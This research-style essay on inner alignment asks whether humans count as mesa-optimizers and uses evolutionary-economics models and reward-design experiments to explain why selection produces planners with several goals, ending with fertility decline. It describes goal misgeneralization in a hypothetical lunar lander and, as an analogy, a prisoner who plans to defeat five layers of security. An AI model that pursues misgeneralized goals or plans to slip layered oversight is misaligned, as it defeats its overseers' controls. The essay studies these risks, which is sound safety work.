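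However, walking up to a lever is not the same as planning. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats did not work harder at an action that had earned them salt until they had tasted salt again while deprived. Similarly, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed for pellets, unless the rats had already eaten pellets when they were less hungry. A change in the body's state can therefore immediately change what attracts an animal, but the value of an action it learned earlier may not change until it has experienced the reward in the new state.

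Even so, the rats in the salt experiment had learned what the lever signalled, and the state of their bodies determined whether that was good or bad. This rules out the simple account that an animal learns what is good and then pursues it. In people, too, the ranking of outcomes changes over a day without any change in beliefs. Someone may be planning dinner at six o'clock and, at eleven, be planning only how to get to bed.

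### Is a list of rules an objective?

One could describe the rats as having a single fixed objective, "seek salt when short of it and avoid it otherwise", or as having two objectives that alternate. AI safety researchers have argued over much the same choice in how to describe humans, because Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires the system to represent its objective explicitly.

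One critic of the definition argues that humans do not meet it, even though they are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer. A person making a decision usually considers no more than three or four options, so whatever brought those options to mind has already ruled out most of the alternatives. There is also little reason to think that the brain checks the options against a stored formula. The critic predicts that it would be very hard to extract a consistent formula from a human brain.

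One could reply that people who plot a terrorist attack or work out how to get out of debt are surely searching for a plan that meets a goal. The critic accepts that someone who lists every option and its cost in a spreadsheet, then picks the cheapest, would meet the definition. But most human action consists of things like walking around, looking for food and talking to people.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "search". *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines it as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one, and treats it as a matter of degree. A route-finding program may evaluate millions of candidates, while a person may evaluate a few dozen and rely on analogies for the rest, which makes human reasoning "not very search-like". In the discussion that follows, John Wentworth defends a broader definition, under which search means taking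 any problem from a wide range and returning a plan that solves it. People are good at this because they break problems down and reuse old ideas, so by this definition, testing fewer candidates can be a sign of better search.

The critic's main example is an agent that does no search. It repeatedly observes the world, decides which of several listed situations it is in, and carries out the routine for that situation. The critic calls it a switch-case agent, after the switch or case statements that programmers use to choose among routines in this way, and illustrates it with a simulated lunar lander.

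1. In training, the landing pad is always red. What really makes it a landing pad is that it lies between two flags, but the lander earns the same reward whichever feature it responds to.
2. Training produces three rules. If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right at 50. If it is to the right, swap those figures. If it is directly below, run both at 35 per cent.
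3. After training, the lander meets a blue landing pad and a crater that someone has painted red.
4. The rules still work perfectly well for reaching red ground, so the lander steers itself skilfully into the crater.

The agent never imagines two possible landings and compares them. Better information about the ground would not help, because it has located the red patch correctly. It fails in the same way as the CoinRun agents, and does so without any search. The critic adds that the routines in such an agent could be very powerful, and that some could be searches, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. The fault could still lie in the outer list of rules that determines when those routines run.

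A defender of the original definition replies that this is still optimization, with the switch choosing the objective. An objective can have separate pieces for separate situations, and if the pieces are fixed and simple, someone inspecting the system should be able to identify them. The critic thinks this makes the word "optimization" so broad that it means nothing. Suppose someone has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is more natural to state that rule than to say the person is maximizing "doctor if heads, lawyer if tails". The defender's reasoning would also make a pocket calculator an optimizer, since it could be said to maximize the chance of displaying whatever it is built to display.

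The defender is more worried about an objective that changes because of the agent's own search, and thinks humans seem to have such objectives. For example, a woman takes up running because she has worked out that it will help her lose weight. She comes to love it, and two years later she is planning her holidays around races. Her search changed what she ranks highly, and that changed what she searched for next. Reading off her list of goals once would not be enough, because the list depends on plans she has not made yet.

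Another reader of the exchange sketched an agent that falls between the lander and a pure planner. If it is in pain, it cries and flails about. If an attractive mate is straight ahead, it moves forward and grins. Otherwise, it searches over its possible actions and takes the one it expects to produce the most grandchildren. The reader argued that the two reflexes hardly matter, since the agent would still be an optimizer in much the same sense without them. The reader later withdrew the objection after realizing that the critic had allowed for routines that search. Apart from its last rule, though, this agent is more like a person than the lander is. People also search, but for a good meal, a safe home or the approval of their friends, and hardly ever for grandchildren as such.

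The devaluation test makes some of this dispute unnecessary. The lander's rules contain no predicted outcome, so an experimenter has none to devalue without retraining the lander. People usually stop pursuing a reward as soon as they hear that it has become a loss. They must therefore have some idea of what their action leads to and some current ranking of that result, whether or not anyone could find the ranking in their brains. The argument from human evolution requires only that such predictions and rankings guide what people do, although the critic is probably right that humans fail the definition if "explicit" means easy to extract.

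### What the argument needs

Here, "humans search" can mean that people sometimes predict the results of a few possible actions, usually only a few steps ahead, and choose the one that best satisfies the drives and aims active at the time.

Planning only some of the time is enough to matter. Suppose a prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90 per cent of the time. A prisoner who would walk out of an open door but never thinks about escaping has a one in 100,000 chance of finding all five open at once. A second prisoner spends 23 hours a day reading and chatting like the first, but uses the remaining hour to work out how to make all five fail together. The guards should be far more worried about the second prisoner, even though the two behave alike most of the time.

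Because humans plan only sometimes, the argument can also use only some human failures. De Wit and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but did not do so in a meeting room. Eating it may have been bad for them, but the cinema seems to have triggered it, so it is weak evidence about a planner's goals. Someone who thinks ahead, gets a prescription and takes a contraceptive pill every day is much better evidence, even if taking the pill has since become a habit.

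Because people look only a few steps ahead, they can also act against their own goals even when the goals are not at fault. A player who loses a game of four-in-a-row by missing a threat six moves away still wanted to win. A parent who moves to a cheaper town for the children's sake, and later finds that the schools are bad, predicted wrongly.

The cases are harder when a person has several rankings. Someone may carefully plan a diet after breakfast and, at four o'clock, just as carefully plan a trip to the bakery. Both plans may succeed, and neither serves the wrong goal by its own ranking. The fact that the person plans therefore doesn't show whether they have one consistent set of goals, or explain why selection would produce a planner with several rankings.

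## Why selection gives a limited planner many goals

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show that if a creature that can plan has an imperfect understanding of the world, selection will usually favour wanting other things as well as surviving descendants. They accept that wanting only to have as many surviving descendants as possible would be the best design for a creature that fully understood how the world works. Such a creature could work out for itself that this goal requires eating, keeping warm and finding a partner, and it would stop eating whenever eating no longer helped.

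Economists who work on this question write as if evolution were a designer choosing what a creature wants. This is shorthand for natural selection acting on inherited tastes.

### A single choice

Suppose someone finds a bees' nest and can either take the honey or leave it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The chance of success is *p* for a person who takes the honey and *q* for one who leaves it. Both can vary, because some bees are fiercer than others and other food is sometimes scarce. The person doesn't know *p* or *q*, but estimates each from a noisy signal, such as the sound of the nest or the state of the berry bushes.

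The model's crucial restriction is that the person must use the same rule for every signal. A good statistician would trust the sound of a nest more than the state of the bushes if they knew that only the sound was informative. The person in the model cannot do this. Samuelson and Swinkels justify the restriction by arguing that mutations can easily make sexual desire a little stronger or weaker. Mutations can much less easily produce a brain that knows from birth that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, and that the figure depends on the partner's age and health. Similarly, a liking for carrots can spread without anyone knowing about vitamin A.

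The person gets a utility of 1 from success and 0 from failure, plus a utility *y* from the act of taking the honey, whatever happens afterwards. So *y* is simply how much the person likes honey. Let Δ = *p* − *q* be the true advantage of taking it, and let δ be the person's estimate of that advantage. The person takes the honey when

*y* + δ > 0

If *y* is 0, only success matters to them. Proposition 1 of the paper gives the *y* that leads to the most success:

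E{Δ | δ = −*y*} = 0

The left-hand side is the average true advantage on occasions when the person's estimate is exactly −*y*. On these occasions the liking for honey just balances its apparent danger, so the person is undecided. If taking the honey is in fact better on average in these cases, people who like honey slightly more will do better, and selection will strengthen the taste. If leaving it is better, selection will weaken the taste. The best taste is the one at which neither change would help. (This assumes that the true advantage does not, on average, fall as the estimate rises.)

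Wanting only success is therefore best if and only if E{Δ | δ = 0} = 0, meaning that when the two options look equally good to the person, they really are equally good on average. The person can be badly wrong about nests that look very safe or very dangerous, since a slight liking for honey would not change those decisions. But someone who reads signals imperfectly will meet the condition only by coincidence.

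A taste for an act therefore makes up for the part of the act's value that the person fails to see, rather than measuring its full value. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship.

### How strong the taste should be

In the simplest case the true advantage rises in a straight line with the estimate:

E{Δ | δ = *t*} = *a* + *bt*, with *a* and *b* both positive

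Setting *t* = −*y* and making the result zero gives *a* − *by* = 0, so the best taste is

*y* = *a*/*b*

Selection can favor a liking for honey even when the person already overrates it on average. Let *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, and suppose the person's estimate of honey's advantage averages 0.4. The true advantage then averages only 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. But when the person thinks that taking the honey is worse by 0.2, the options are really equal, and a taste can change only close decisions like these. The best *y* is therefore 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which is a liking.

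In the formula, less informative estimates mean a smaller *b*, which makes *y* larger. If *b* fell to 0.05, *y* would be 2, and the person would take the honey whatever they believed. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking is like this. We can put it off for only a few seconds, probably because our ancestors hardly ever had reliable information that not blinking was a good idea.

In their second example, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the person sees it exactly. The chance of success without the honey, *q*, is always 1/3, but the person's signal of it is pure noise, also equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person treats both signals as accurate, so δ is *p* minus the noise.

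To find the best taste, take the cases in which the estimate is some negative number *t*. The noise must then be *p* − *t*. Since it cannot be more than 1, *p* cannot be more than 1 + *t*. Within these cases *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 + *t*, with an average of (1 + *t*)/2. Subtracting the true *q* of 1/3 gives

E{Δ | δ = *t*} = 1/6 + *t*/2

So *a* is 1/6, *b* is 1/2, and the best *y* is 1/3. For other values of *q* in this set-up, the same steps give *y* = 1 − 2*q*.

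The person in this example is biased, because the noise averages 1/2 and makes leaving the honey look safer than it is. Samuelson and Swinkels also construct a case without this bias, in which the person's estimates of both options are right on average. The best *y* is still not zero, but in this case it is a dislike.

### The same taste after the food supply changes

Samuelson and Swinkels work out the best taste but not how often it succeeds, which is easy to calculate. Someone with taste *y* who sees a given *p* takes the honey with probability *p* + *y*, or with certainty if that sum is more than 1. Averaged over all values of *p*, a person with no taste for honey succeeds with probability 0.500, and a person with a taste of 1/3 succeeds with probability of about 0.525. This 5 per cent advantage is small, but it recurs in every generation.

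Suppose other food becomes plentiful, so that *q* rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The nests are as dangerous as before, and the signal about *q* is still noise. The formula now gives a best taste of 1 − 2 × 2/3 = −1/3, a dislike as strong as the old liking.

| What the person knows | Taste for honey | Success when *q* = 1/3 | Success when *q* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* only | None | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| *p* only | 1/3 | 0.525 | 0.599 |
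| *p* only | −1/3 | 0.432 | 0.691 |
| *p* and *q* | 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| *p* and *q* | None | 0.556 | 0.722 |

The liking for honey that helped in the old environment lowers success in the new one from 0.667 to about 0.599. People still do better overall than their ancestors, but only because food is plentiful.

The fourth row describes a perfect planner with the old taste for honey. This person knows *p* and *q* exactly and takes the honey whenever *p* + 1/3 is greater than *q*. In the old environment they always take it, even from a nest that is almost certain to kill them. They succeed 0.5 of the time, which is worse than the 0.525 of the ancestor who had the same taste and knew much less. The ancestor's liking for honey made up for a mistake about *q*, so a person who has the liking without the mistake takes honey too often.

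In the new environment, better knowledge raises success from 0.599 to 0.667, but a perfect planner with no taste for honey would reach 0.722. (The fourth row matches the first only because of the numbers chosen.) The shortfall is the same in both environments. A perfect planner with the taste goes wrong only when taking the honey is worse by less than *y*. Such cases are a fraction *y* of the total, and each reduces success by *y*/2 on average, so the loss is *y*²/2 = 1/18, or about 0.056. Better knowledge can't reduce this loss, because the planner already makes no mistakes about the facts.

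The perfect planner does well by their own standards. In the old environment their average utility, counting both success and the enjoyment of honey, is 0.500 + 1/3 = 0.833, while the ancestor with the same taste averaged about 0.784. Their goals are also perfectly coherent, since they weigh honey against survival at the same rate every time. The failure is in faithfulness, and the example shows that better cognition does not repair it. But it does not show that cleverer planners stray further in general, since the extra knowledge did harm in one environment and good in the other.

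### A steak on the table

The person described so far has two goals and one consistent ranking. But people's rankings can depend on what is in front of them, as when someone plans a diet at breakfast and abandons it when they smell a bakery. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection could favour this kind of dependence too.

They compare eating a steak that is already there with going hunting for one. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of today's hunt, because herds move and the hunter can see where they have gone. The same person is a poor judge of whether to skip a meal, since a famine may come after many good years. If a single liking for steak governs both decisions, people will either go on hunts that they rightly think are dangerous or pass up meals they ought to eat.

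One solution is a moderate liking for steak together with some discomfort at leaving a steak that is in view. In a numerical example, accepting has the same average chance of success, 9/16, whether the steak has to be hunted or is already on the table. When it has to be hunted, the chance varies between 1/8 and 1, so knowing it is very useful, and the best push towards accepting is 1/8. When it is on the table, the chance varies only between 3/8 and 3/4, so the person's judgement is less useful, and the best push is 3/8. A liking of 1/8 everywhere, plus a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten, gives the best push in both situations.

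Someone built like this will feel worse after seeing a steak and refusing it than if they had never seen it. They may avoid steakhouses even when they are sure they would order the salad. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this conflict is useful in the environment that produced it, and is not simply a result of moving to a new one. So the fact that people today want different things at breakfast and outside the bakery does not show that modern life has broken up goals that used to be consistent.

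### Too few children to learn from

A creature that wanted only offspring would have little experience from which to learn which acts produce them, because each individual has very few. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the opposite odds. An individual tries each option once, then commits to whichever produced more, tossing a coin if they tie.

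- A wins outright with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
- B wins outright with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
- They tie with probability 4/9, and the coin then picks B half the time.

The individual therefore commits to B, the worse option, with probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. More trials would reduce this probability, but slowly. Trying each option three times would take nine offspring on average, and the individual would still choose wrongly about 21 per cent of the time.

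An individual born with a liking for A never makes this mistake. Once committed, such individuals average 5/3 offspring, against 14/9 for those who have to find out for themselves. If that difference held in each generation, the family with the inborn liking would be about twice as large as the other after ten generations. The liking in effect reflects the experience of thousands of ancestors, each of whom had only a few offspring as evidence.

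Individuals still have plenty to learn. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, modelled the problem as a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. In this model, the machines pay out in consumption, such as food, which arrives often enough to learn from. An inborn utility function reflects how each rate of consumption affects the expected number of offspring. With this function and a simple rule of thumb, individuals can adapt to machines with any odds, including machines none of their ancestors encountered.

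Experience sometimes comes too late to help. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms. Suppose that each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and that otherwise the walker notices nothing. Eating a poisonous mushroom is twice as dangerous, with a 2 in 1,000 chance of death, but it makes the survivors very ill. They will not eat it again, so 99.8 per cent of people who make this mistake survive it. People who wrongly believe the swamp is safe get no such warning, and after 1,000 crossings only about 37 per cent of them would still be alive. An inborn fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore much more useful for snakes than for mushrooms.

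### Inherited and local knowledge

Individuals also know things that selection could not have built into them, such as where food is today. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) models a choice that depends on both kinds of knowledge. In the model, "Nature" knows a fact if it stayed the same long enough for selection to shape tastes to fit it, and the individual knows the local conditions.

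Rayo and Robson consider an individual who knows the local conditions but lacks nature's knowledge, and whose utility function cannot adjust to those conditions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an individual who wants offspring and has an added liking for particular acts will make the best choice that anyone could make with both kinds of knowledge. Wanting offspring alone almost never leads to that choice, because the individual would ignore everything that their ancestors' experience could have contributed. It would be enough if the individual were also born with nature's knowledge. If nature could instead foresee every local condition, it could attach a reward to the right act in each case, and the individual would be an automaton with no use for beliefs. Rayo and Robson think that neither of these two cases describes humans.

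Their simplest example gives a formula for how much the inherited part should count. Let *s* be the best action according to nature's information, *t* the best according to the individual's, and λ the precision of nature's information as a share of the total. The best choice is λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, and a utility function that produces it is

*U* = fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)](*x* − *s*)²

where *x* is the action. Suppose the question is how far to stand from the edge of a cliff. Ancestral experience favours 10 steps, the individual's own judgement is 6, and nature's information is three times as precise, so λ is 3/4. The best distance is 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 6 = 9 steps. The individual does not have to know about the ancestors, only to feel increasingly uneasy at distances other than 10.

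If someone puts up a strong railing, 2 steps may be far enough. A person with the same utility function who knows this for certain will still stand 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 2 = 8 steps away. Like the perfect planner who took too much honey, this person has no false beliefs to correct.

Rayo and Robson make a similar point with hikers crossing Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many to cross. People rarely have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so a strong inherited fear does little harm. They often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave that decision mostly to their judgement. Rayo and Robson concede that in modern conditions, especially with contraception, this arrangement may no longer serve reproduction best.

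### Rewards for simulated foragers

Computer scientists have tested the same idea by building limited agents and searching for the goals that make them perform best. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the standard by which someone judges an agent from the reward that the agent itself tries to obtain. They define the optimal reward function as

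*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the history of an agent's whole life when it pursues reward *r*, *F* is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over lives in many different environments. Fitness itself is one candidate for *r*, so the best reward does at least as well as fitness, and the question is whether it does better.

In one experiment, the agent lived in a grid with two boxes, whose positions changed from one life to the next. It could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalized hunger slightly, and penalized it less while a box was opening. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and learned the way to both,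 so they were ready when food appeared. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

This looks like the division between inherited and local knowledge. Opening boxes was useful in every life, so it was worth building into the reward. The boxes were in different places each time, so the agent had to learn where they were.

A limit on planning creates a similar need. Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) compares people to the chess program Deep Blue, which could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scored the positions it reached by features such as the pieces left. In experiments by van Opheusden and colleagues, people playing four in a row seemed to score positions in much the same way. Likings for food and sex could be scores of this kind, attached to outcomes a person can foresee when grandchildren are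 too far off to predict. Changing the goal can do even more than scoring the end of a search. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) showed that, for many planning agents, any behaviour produced by such a scoring method can also be produced by changing the reward, but not the reverse.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured how the benefit of extra goals depends on how far ahead an agent plans. A simulated bird lived in a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors. One worm sat at the end of a corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could see the worm, but reaching it might require planning eight steps ahead. A bird that cared only about eating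 and planned only three steps ahead often had no plan that reached the worm, in which case it moved at random.

The researchers added a reward for doing things that the bird had not done recently in the same place. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they looked for the best balance between this reward and the one for eating. The extra reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird moved at random because it did not plan, or from depth 8 up, where it could always plan its way to the worm. It helped a great deal at the depths in between. In some cases, a bird with the extra reward did as well as a bird that was rewarded only for eating and planned two steps further ahead.

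In a second experiment, the bird had unlimited planning depth but could see the worm only when standing on it. It also could not remember which corridors it had already checked.

| Bird | Weight on eating | Weight on doing something new | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Cares only about eating | 1 | 0 | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
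| Has the best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | – | – | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird in the second row had exactly the same goal as its designers and no limit on how far ahead it could plan, yet it did far worse than a bird moving at random. Singh and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment, explain that such a bird gets stuck because it keeps expecting food where it has found food before. The successful bird put nearly seven times as much weight on doing something new as on eating, although only eating counted towards its score.

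These results fit the prediction that a planner with no limits gains nothing from extra goals. But Sorg and colleagues chose the reward separately for each planning depth, so the result at depth 8 doesn't show what would happen to a bird whose reward suited depth 3 and which then learned to plan further. The perfect planner that kept an old liking for honey is a small example of that situation, and it suggests that an extra goal can become harmful once the limit is gone.

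### When the extra goals carry over

A useful taste does not always become harmful when the environment changes. In two more experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a faulty understanding of one part of its world. One world had a dark room where the bird could not tell two squares apart, and the other had a square with a strong fan whose wind depended on where the worm was. In each world, the best reward included a dislike of places that the bird was bad at predicting, so it took the long way round.

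They then swapped the rewards. In the windy world, a bird given the reward chosen for the dark room ate 0.0782 worms per step, close to the 0.0806 it ate with the reward chosen for the windy world. A bird rewarded only for eating ate 0.0335. In the dark room, the two chosen rewards did equally well. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary test. The result differs from the honey example because the bird had much the same weakness in both worlds, so avoiding places it understood badly helped in each. The liking for honey made up for an error in one direction, and that error changed direction when food became plentiful.

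Having several goals may even help when conditions keep changing. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* describes simulated agents that had to keep several bodily quantities in balance. Agents made up of separate learners, one for each quantity, did better than agents with a single learner.

### What the models take for granted

All these models assume an agent with a particular limit, such as a single rule for reading signals or a fixed planning depth, and are used to find which goals suit that agent. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that nobody uses one rule for everything, but argue that some such limit must apply because people meet far more kinds of situation than any brain could have separate rules for. They also show that a better rule would not solve the problem. In their second example, a rule can make *y* = 0 best for one value of *q*, but the same rule will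 be wrong for every other value.

The models also assume that selection has had time to find the best goals, and none of the economists' models follows a population through the generations. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that one person's success does not depend on what others do, which avoids the difficulties that arise when selection rewards relative success. Finally, a taste can evolve only if whatever it makes up for stays the same for many generations. A liking for honey of 1/3, for example, requires food to remain scarce for that long.

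The models show that we should expect selection to produce a planner with many goals, even in an unchanging world. Whether human tastes arose this way is a separate question. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore much of what other evolutionary theorists have proposed about the mind, and that taking their ideas seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

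If the models are right, selection should also weaken a taste as planners come to understand more. In the honey example, the best taste for someone who knows both *p* and *q* is zero. But the taste would take many generations to fade, whereas people can learn a new fact about *q* in an afternoon.

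## Contraception, children and falling birth rates

Birth rates have fallen a long way, but they began falling well before the pill, and part of the reason seems to be what people want for their children rather than what they want from sex. This complicates the example that people who make the argument from human evolution cite most often, which is contraception. They usually say that people wanted sex, found a way to have it without children, and birth rates collapsed.

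### How far birth rates have fallen

The standard measure is the total fertility rate, which Our World in Data defines as the average number of children a woman would have if, at every age, she gave birth at the rate that women of that age did in a given year. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace its population. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the figure for the whole world at about 2.2, which is higher because more children die young in some countries. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* describes their argument that official statistics lag behind recent declines and that the world has already dropped below replacement. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026)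 reports that they expect the world's population to peak in 2056, about three decades sooner than the UN does.

Fertility rates are much lower in rich countries. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). In 2025, the rate was 1.497 in Australia, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Births, Australia, 2025* (2026), and 1.14 in Japan, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. The American birth rate is also at a record low, although women over 30 are having more babies (Mann, 2026, *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*).

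Because women are having children later, these figures somewhat overstate the fall in family size. If every woman delayed having children by two years, the birth rate would drop for a while even if each eventually had as many as before. Counting the children women have had by the end of their childbearing years avoids this problem, but it means waiting decades for the data.

About half the world's women of childbearing age use some form of contraception. In a comparison of 140 populations, the average was 6.1 children in the 70 where couples did not deliberately limit their families and 2.6 in the 70 where they did. The populations without deliberate limits also differed from one another by up to 6.5 children, so even there people did not simply have as many children as the human body allows.

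Most people who use contraception still want children at some point. *What do men want* reports that men and women in developing countries usually agree on the ideal family size, and that when they differ, the men more often want more children. In Europe, surveys have long found that two is the most popular number, and if all Europeans had two children, the continent's population would come close to replacing itself. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) offers an explanation for the shortfall. People who spend their twenties on education, work and finding a suitable partner start late, and some then find that they can no longer have as many children as they wanted. That part of the decline is a planning problem, because these people still want children.

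### Before the pill

Kaplan and colleagues date the first detectable declines in birth rates in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand to between 1880 and 1920. France's decline was under way by the start of the nineteenth century and had begun in some places in the eighteenth. Demographers describe the whole change as a fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. The pill did not go on sale until 1960. It and other modern methods were available for the later declines in much of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, which Kaplan and colleagues place between 1965 and 1985.

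French couples in the early nineteenth century limited births mostly through withdrawal and abstinence. Both methods give up some of the pleasure that people were supposedly trying to keep, so a couple who wanted only sex, and had children as a side effect, would have had no reason to use them. These couples must have wanted a smaller family enough to give up some of that pleasure, and the origin of that wish needs explaining. The pill later made the wish much easier to act on.

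### Three explanations

One common explanation, which biologists call "adaptive lag", is that selection shaped people to seek sex and status but not a particular family size, and has not had time to adjust them to contraception. Colleran (2016) reviews the competing theories in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* and notes that many evolutionary psychologists take this view, but that almost nobody has developed it into a theory of fertility decline. Adaptive lag explains well how people can have frequent sex and few children, but not why they settle on two or why the French began having fewer children so early.

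A second explanation starts from how much parents invest in each child. Kaplan and colleagues argue that among foragers, nearly all wealth was food, which the body turned into births without any planning. A well-fed mother conceived again sooner, and longer breastfeeding delayed the next pregnancy. Parents also adjusted how much they taught and fed each child according to the rewards of skill. Money and education disrupted this system because the ovaries do not respond to money, while parents' inclination to invest in their children still responds strongly to the rewards of skill.

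Those rewards have grown. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) report that American men with a graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as those with only an elementary education in 1958, and more than 3.5 times as much by 1990. Other changes also encourage parents to have fewer children and invest more in each. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, observe that children in farming and foraging societies help to produce food from an early age, and that grandparents and other relatives help to raise them. In a modern city, children earn nothing and relatives live further away. Nearly every child also survives, so parents can be confident that what they spend will not be wasted.

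The pattern within countries fits this explanation fairly well. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school had 2.77 children on average, those with a bachelor's degree 1.95 and those with a graduate degree 1.43. Income fits less well. Kaplan and Lancaster found that richer people in modern societies usually had the same number of children as others or fewer, although they should have more if children are expensive. They suggest that children of educated parents gain more from each year of schooling, so their parents choose to spend more on each child. The relationship between income and family size may also be changing. Among Swedes born between 1940 and 1970, men with higher lifetime earnings had more children, and for women the relationship went from negative to positive across those birth years.

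If this explanation is right, the usual account attributes falling birth rates to the wrong drive. A couple who stop at two children so that each can have a quiet bedroom and a university education are acting out of love for their children. That love still helps both children thrive, but it also leads to fewer births.

The third explanation is that people learn family size from one another. Over two centuries, populations with different religions, languages and economies have converged on about two children, which Colleran thinks is hard to explain without cultural transmission. Copying successful people is usually a good way to learn, because it saves working everything out alone. But doctors, professors and company directors have often delayed having children to advance their careers, and people who copy them may also have small families, even if this doesn't help their own careers. Another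 theory is that relatives tend to encourage people to have children, because they have a genetic interest in it, and that people hear less of this encouragement as they move to cities and spend their time with friends and colleagues.

The evidence for the cultural explanation is hard to separate from the evidence for the other two. Colleran says that there are only a modest number of models and that their predictions often resemble those of rival theories. If small families spread in a district after a school opens, parents could be responding to the value of education, the schoolteacher's example, or both. Colleran proposes studying separately how low fertility begins, how it spreads and what sustains it. For instance, the rising value of skills may have started the decline among educated families, and everyone else may then have copied them. This seems more likely to me than any of the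 three explanations alone, and it would mean that people use contraception to have the smaller families they want for other reasons.

### Do small families win in the end?

A small family today could still be good for a person's genes in the long run. Suppose one couple has two children and another has six. If the two grow up rich and healthy and each have more than three times as many children as each of the six, the first couple will have more grandchildren. Some evolutionary anthropologists have argued that low modern fertility is adaptive for roughly this reason.

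In 1995, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether having fewer children leads to more grandchildren, using a sample of about 7,100 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The men with the most children, more than twelve, had the most grandchildren, but the most common number of children was two. Growing up in a large family reduced people's education and earnings, but not the number of children they had.

Counting grandchildren may be too early to tell whether having fewer children reduces long-term fitness. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used Swedish registers to follow 13,672 people born in an Uppsala hospital between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. They also knew the social position and number of children of these people's parents, who averaged 3.2 children. The people born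 in the hospital averaged 1.7.

Smaller families did bring social success. People who grew up in families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, were much more likely to go to university, and had higher incomes. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. It was still detectable in the original parents' great-grandchildren, though by then family size explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in education.

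To see whether this success turned into descendants, Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness in 2009:

*F* = sum over living descendants of (relatedness × expected number of future children)

Relatedness halves with each generation, so it is 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild. For example, a woman might have two children who are too old to have more, four grandchildren who can each expect another 0.5 children, and three great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.8. Her own children no longer add anything directly to her fitness, which is 4 × 1/4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1/8 × 1.8 = 0.5 + 0.675, or about 1.2.

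Estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children, with a correlation of 0.84. It showed no sign of levelling off in the largest families, and this was true for people from both richer and poorer backgrounds. If small families had been an advantage, estimated fitness would have peaked at a moderate number of children. Descendants of small families were no more likely to survive childhood or marry, and they did not have more children to make up for their smaller numbers.

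Both studies were observational, which could hide a real disadvantage of having many children. Health and wealth might lead couples to have large families and also help their descendants succeed. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder warn about this in their review but still conclude that modern low fertility is unlikely to maximize fitness. The hidden disadvantage would have to be very large to reverse the result.

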